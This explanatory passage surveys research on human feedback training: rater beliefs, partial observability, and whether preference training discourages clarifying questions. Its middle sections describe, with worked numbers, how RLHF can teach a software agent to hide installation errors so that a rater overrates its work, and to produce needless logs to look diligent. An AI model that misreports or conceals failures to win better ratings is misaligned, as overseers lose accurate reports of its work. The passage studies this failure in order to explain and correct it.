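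Developers have also moved towards rewarding honesty directly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes recent reinforcement learning methods that explicitly penalise invented facts.

### When raters see only part of the work

With ratings, the gap in knowledge often runs the other way, because a model can have access to things that its raters never see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study a rater who judges a software agent by its log, the record of messages that its commands produce. She works out what probably happened and rates the agent's work accordingly:

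apparent value = Σ P(what happened | what she saw) × value of what happened

Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything, so it trains the agent to maximise this apparent value.

In one example, an agent has installed drivers and can now try to install a program called CUDA. Stopping here is worth 1 point. Success brings the total to 11, and failure lowers it to −4. The agent can also add an instruction that hides error messages. A hidden failure is worth −5 because the rater dislikes having errors hidden, but it leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers.

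Suppose the installation has a 50 per cent chance of success, and that a rater who sees only the message about the drivers thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the agent hid a failure. She values that log at 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1, or −2 points. A visible failure would get −4, so hiding it looks better. The table also shows a second case, in which the installation has only a 10 per cent chance of success and the rater is 90 per cent sure that such a log means a hidden failure:

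| What the agent does next | True value, first case | Apparent value | True value, second case | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |
| Tries to install CUDA and shows any error | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides any error | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the agent should install CUDA and show any error, but RLHF teaches it to hide errors because that appears to be worth 4.5 points. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the rater overestimates the agent more than they would under the best policy, and the agent's apparent value is higher. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. The incentive would disappear here only if the rater were more than 83 per cent sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure.

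In the second case, the rater is that suspicious. The agent should stop, but stopping would look to her like a hidden failure, so it learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail and to report the failure openly. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value so that the rater won't underestimate its performance. In another of their examples, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so the agent produces a long log that the rater doesn't want, to prove that it did the work.

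Lang and colleagues prove that if each event in this setting always produces the same observation, and the policy that RLHF favours isn't truly one of the best, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof also assumes that the best policy used for comparison doesn't maximise apparent value. The problem would disappear if the rater reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved. She would then know, for instance, that an agent which always tries and hides its errors must have failed whenever the log shows nothing.

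The raters in these experiments were simulated, but Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe similar cases with real people. In a 2017 experiment, people watching a video of a simulated robot hand sometimes thought it was holding a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, and they rewarded it for apparently holding the ball. Researchers later found that language models trained on human ratings could mislead people who had little time or expertise to check the models' answers and programs.

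### Modelling what the rater believes

If a learner had information about what the rater thought had happened, it could apply her rating to that instead of to what actually happened. A high rating from someone who mistook a hand in front of the ball for a grasp would then teach the robot that people want it to grasp the ball. Lang, Foote and colleagues tested this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy. It led to the best policy in three.

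It failed in the first case in the table, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors. The rater's choices therefore can't show how she would value success with errors hidden separately from success without hiding them. A learner can fit all her choices and still place too high a value on success with errors hidden. Lang and colleagues prove that when no such ambiguity exists, a small enough error in the learner's model of her beliefs causes only a small error in the values it infers.

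Their method requires a probability for every possible sequence of events, which is far more than anyone could specify for a real task. Lang and Forré therefore assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether the robot grasped the ball, and add up how much they like each one:

true value = Σ (amount of each feature present) × (how much she likes it)

rating = Σ (amount of each feature she thinks is present) × (how much she likes it)

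Suppose she cares only about whether the robot grasped the ball and whether it left the table undamaged. She gives 10 points to a video in which she believes both happened. The learner can't tell how the 10 points divide between the two features. If she gives 6 points to another video in which she believes the robot grasped the ball but damaged the table, grasping must be worth 6 and an undamaged table 4. The learner can now score any combination of the two, including in videos she would misread. (The numbers are invented.)

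Lang and Forré call a model of the rater's beliefs complete when her feedback leaves no such ambiguity about the true values. One way to ensure this is to show her enough different videos that her beliefs about them can be combined to reproduce every combination of features that could really occur. Her beliefs about particular videos may be wrong, as long as the learner knows what she believes.

That condition is demanding because the learner must know which features the rater has in mind and what she believes about each thing she sees. The main theory also assumes that she can give exact scores, although raters usually make comparisons. Lang and Forré relax the first requirement by allowing a broader model that "covers" the true one, meaning it can represent every set of values and ratings that the true model allows. If the broader model is also complete, it can replace the true one.

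They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may contain the features people use. They did not test this preliminary proposal. It depends on the AI model's representations translating into the rater's features in a way that also matches her mistakes, which might not happen if the AI model represents the world more accurately than she does.

### Do ratings discourage questions?

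A model that doesn't know what a user means can ask for clarification. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) studied how often models do this and whether preference training makes them do it less. They looked at three "grounding acts" that people use to build common ground: clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see".

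They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, which covered emotional support, language teaching and persuasion. At each of the expert's turns, GPT-3.5 wrote its own reply to the conversation so far, and GPT-4 then classified the human and machine replies. On average, GPT-3.5's replies were 77.5 per cent less likely than the experts' to contain a grounding act. The gap varied widely, and in the teaching conversations GPT-3.5 asked almost as many follow-up questions as the human teachers.

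The researchers also measured whether models used these acts at the same points as people, using Cohen's kappa. It is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 100, on the scale used here, for perfect agreement. For the emotional support conversations, the results were:

| Who wrote the replies | Replies with follow-up questions | Kappa | Replies with clarifying questions | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
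| People | 27.9% | 36.4 | 3.1% | 48.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.8% | 12.5 | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-3.5, told to ask when necessary | 42.3% | 26.4 | 1.2% | −1.7 |
| Mistral 7B after imitation training | 20.0% | 18.5 | 0.5% | 12.4 |
| Mistral 7B after preference training | 16.0% | 15.3 | 0.9% | 9.8 |

Instructions led GPT-3.5 to generate far more follow-up questions than people did, but often at different points. It generated few clarifying questions, and their timing matched people's no better than chance.

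To isolate the effect of training, Shaikh and colleagues saved ten versions of Mistral 7B at each stage. More imitation training had no clear effect on the model's agreement with people on when to use the three acts. More preference training lowered agreement for all three, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89. But the share of replies with clarifying questions rose from 0.5 to 0.9 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

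The preferences in that experiment were also synthetic. To test human feedback, the researchers used Llama 7B models that another team had trained on three datasets of human preferences. Depending on the training method, grounding acts became 7 or 12 per cent less common on average, and agreement with people fell by about 40 per cent. These averages combine all three acts, so they don't show how much clarifying questions contributed.

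Shaikh and colleagues found a likely cause in the synthetic preference data, where questions appeared in 13.8 per cent of the preferred answers and 18.4 per cent of the rejected ones. The researchers suggest that raters who judge a single reply favour one that is immediately useful, since a question helps only later in the conversation.

Different expectations among raters could produce the same result. Suppose 70 per cent of raters understand a request in the usual way and the rest mean something else. Each prefers a direct answer if it fits what they meant, and a clarifying question if it doesn't. An answer that assumes the usual meaning wins 70 per cent of its comparisons with the clarifying question, so the Bradley–Terry model scores it ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, higher. A model trained only to maximise this score will always assume the usual meaning, and 30 per cent of people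 will get an answer to something they didn't ask. The score won't reflect how badly a wrong answer serves those people, because the comparisons record only wins and losses.

### Questions in real conversations

The 2023 experiments used models to imitate human experts. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) instead examined logs of real conversations with OpenAI models. Users asked for clarification in 6 per cent of their turns, and the assistants did so in 2 per cent of theirs. Users also asked nearly 16 times as many follow-up questions as the assistants. The assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 per cent of their turns, which can substitute for finding out what the user wants.

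In the conversations the researchers used for comparison, where a person played the assistant, the human assistants also asked for clarification in only 2 per cent of their turns, so the models' low rate was not unusual. But people corrected misunderstandings more often with the models, in 18 per cent of their turns compared with 3 per cent with human assistants. The tasks differed between the collections, which may explain part of this gap.

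Misunderstandings also tended to continue. In one of the collections, 12 per cent of users' first messages corrected or rephrased an earlier request, and after such a message, the next had a 30 per cent chance of doing the same. The researchers compiled about 1,800 requests from real conversations to test whether models ask when they should, and most leading models of the time did poorly.

Clarifying questions "remain scarce in practice", according to *Let Me Clarify* (2026). Models that do ask can choose the wrong moment, as three leading models of 2025 did with Pia and Lisa. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested a model on conversations where it had to work out which object a user meant. Without special training, it was right 78.2 per cent of the time when it could ask questions and 79.2 per cent when it always answered directly. Most of its questions were offers of further help,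 such as adding an item to the cart. After training on examples of when to ask, it asked in every ambiguous case and never when the meaning was clear.

*SpeakRL* (2025) also teaches models to ask for clarification, using reinforcement learning to reward it directly. In a study with people, *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) found that a model trained to clarify produced results closer to what they wanted while using about half as much text per round, mainly because it did less internal reasoning.

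Preference training can therefore encourage or discourage clarifying questions, depending on which replies the data favour. In *It Depends* (2025), researchers trained a model on preference data that included replies asking for clarification. The model then asked more questions and hedged more in every language they tested. The researchers concluded that it needed more examples in which a direct answer was better.
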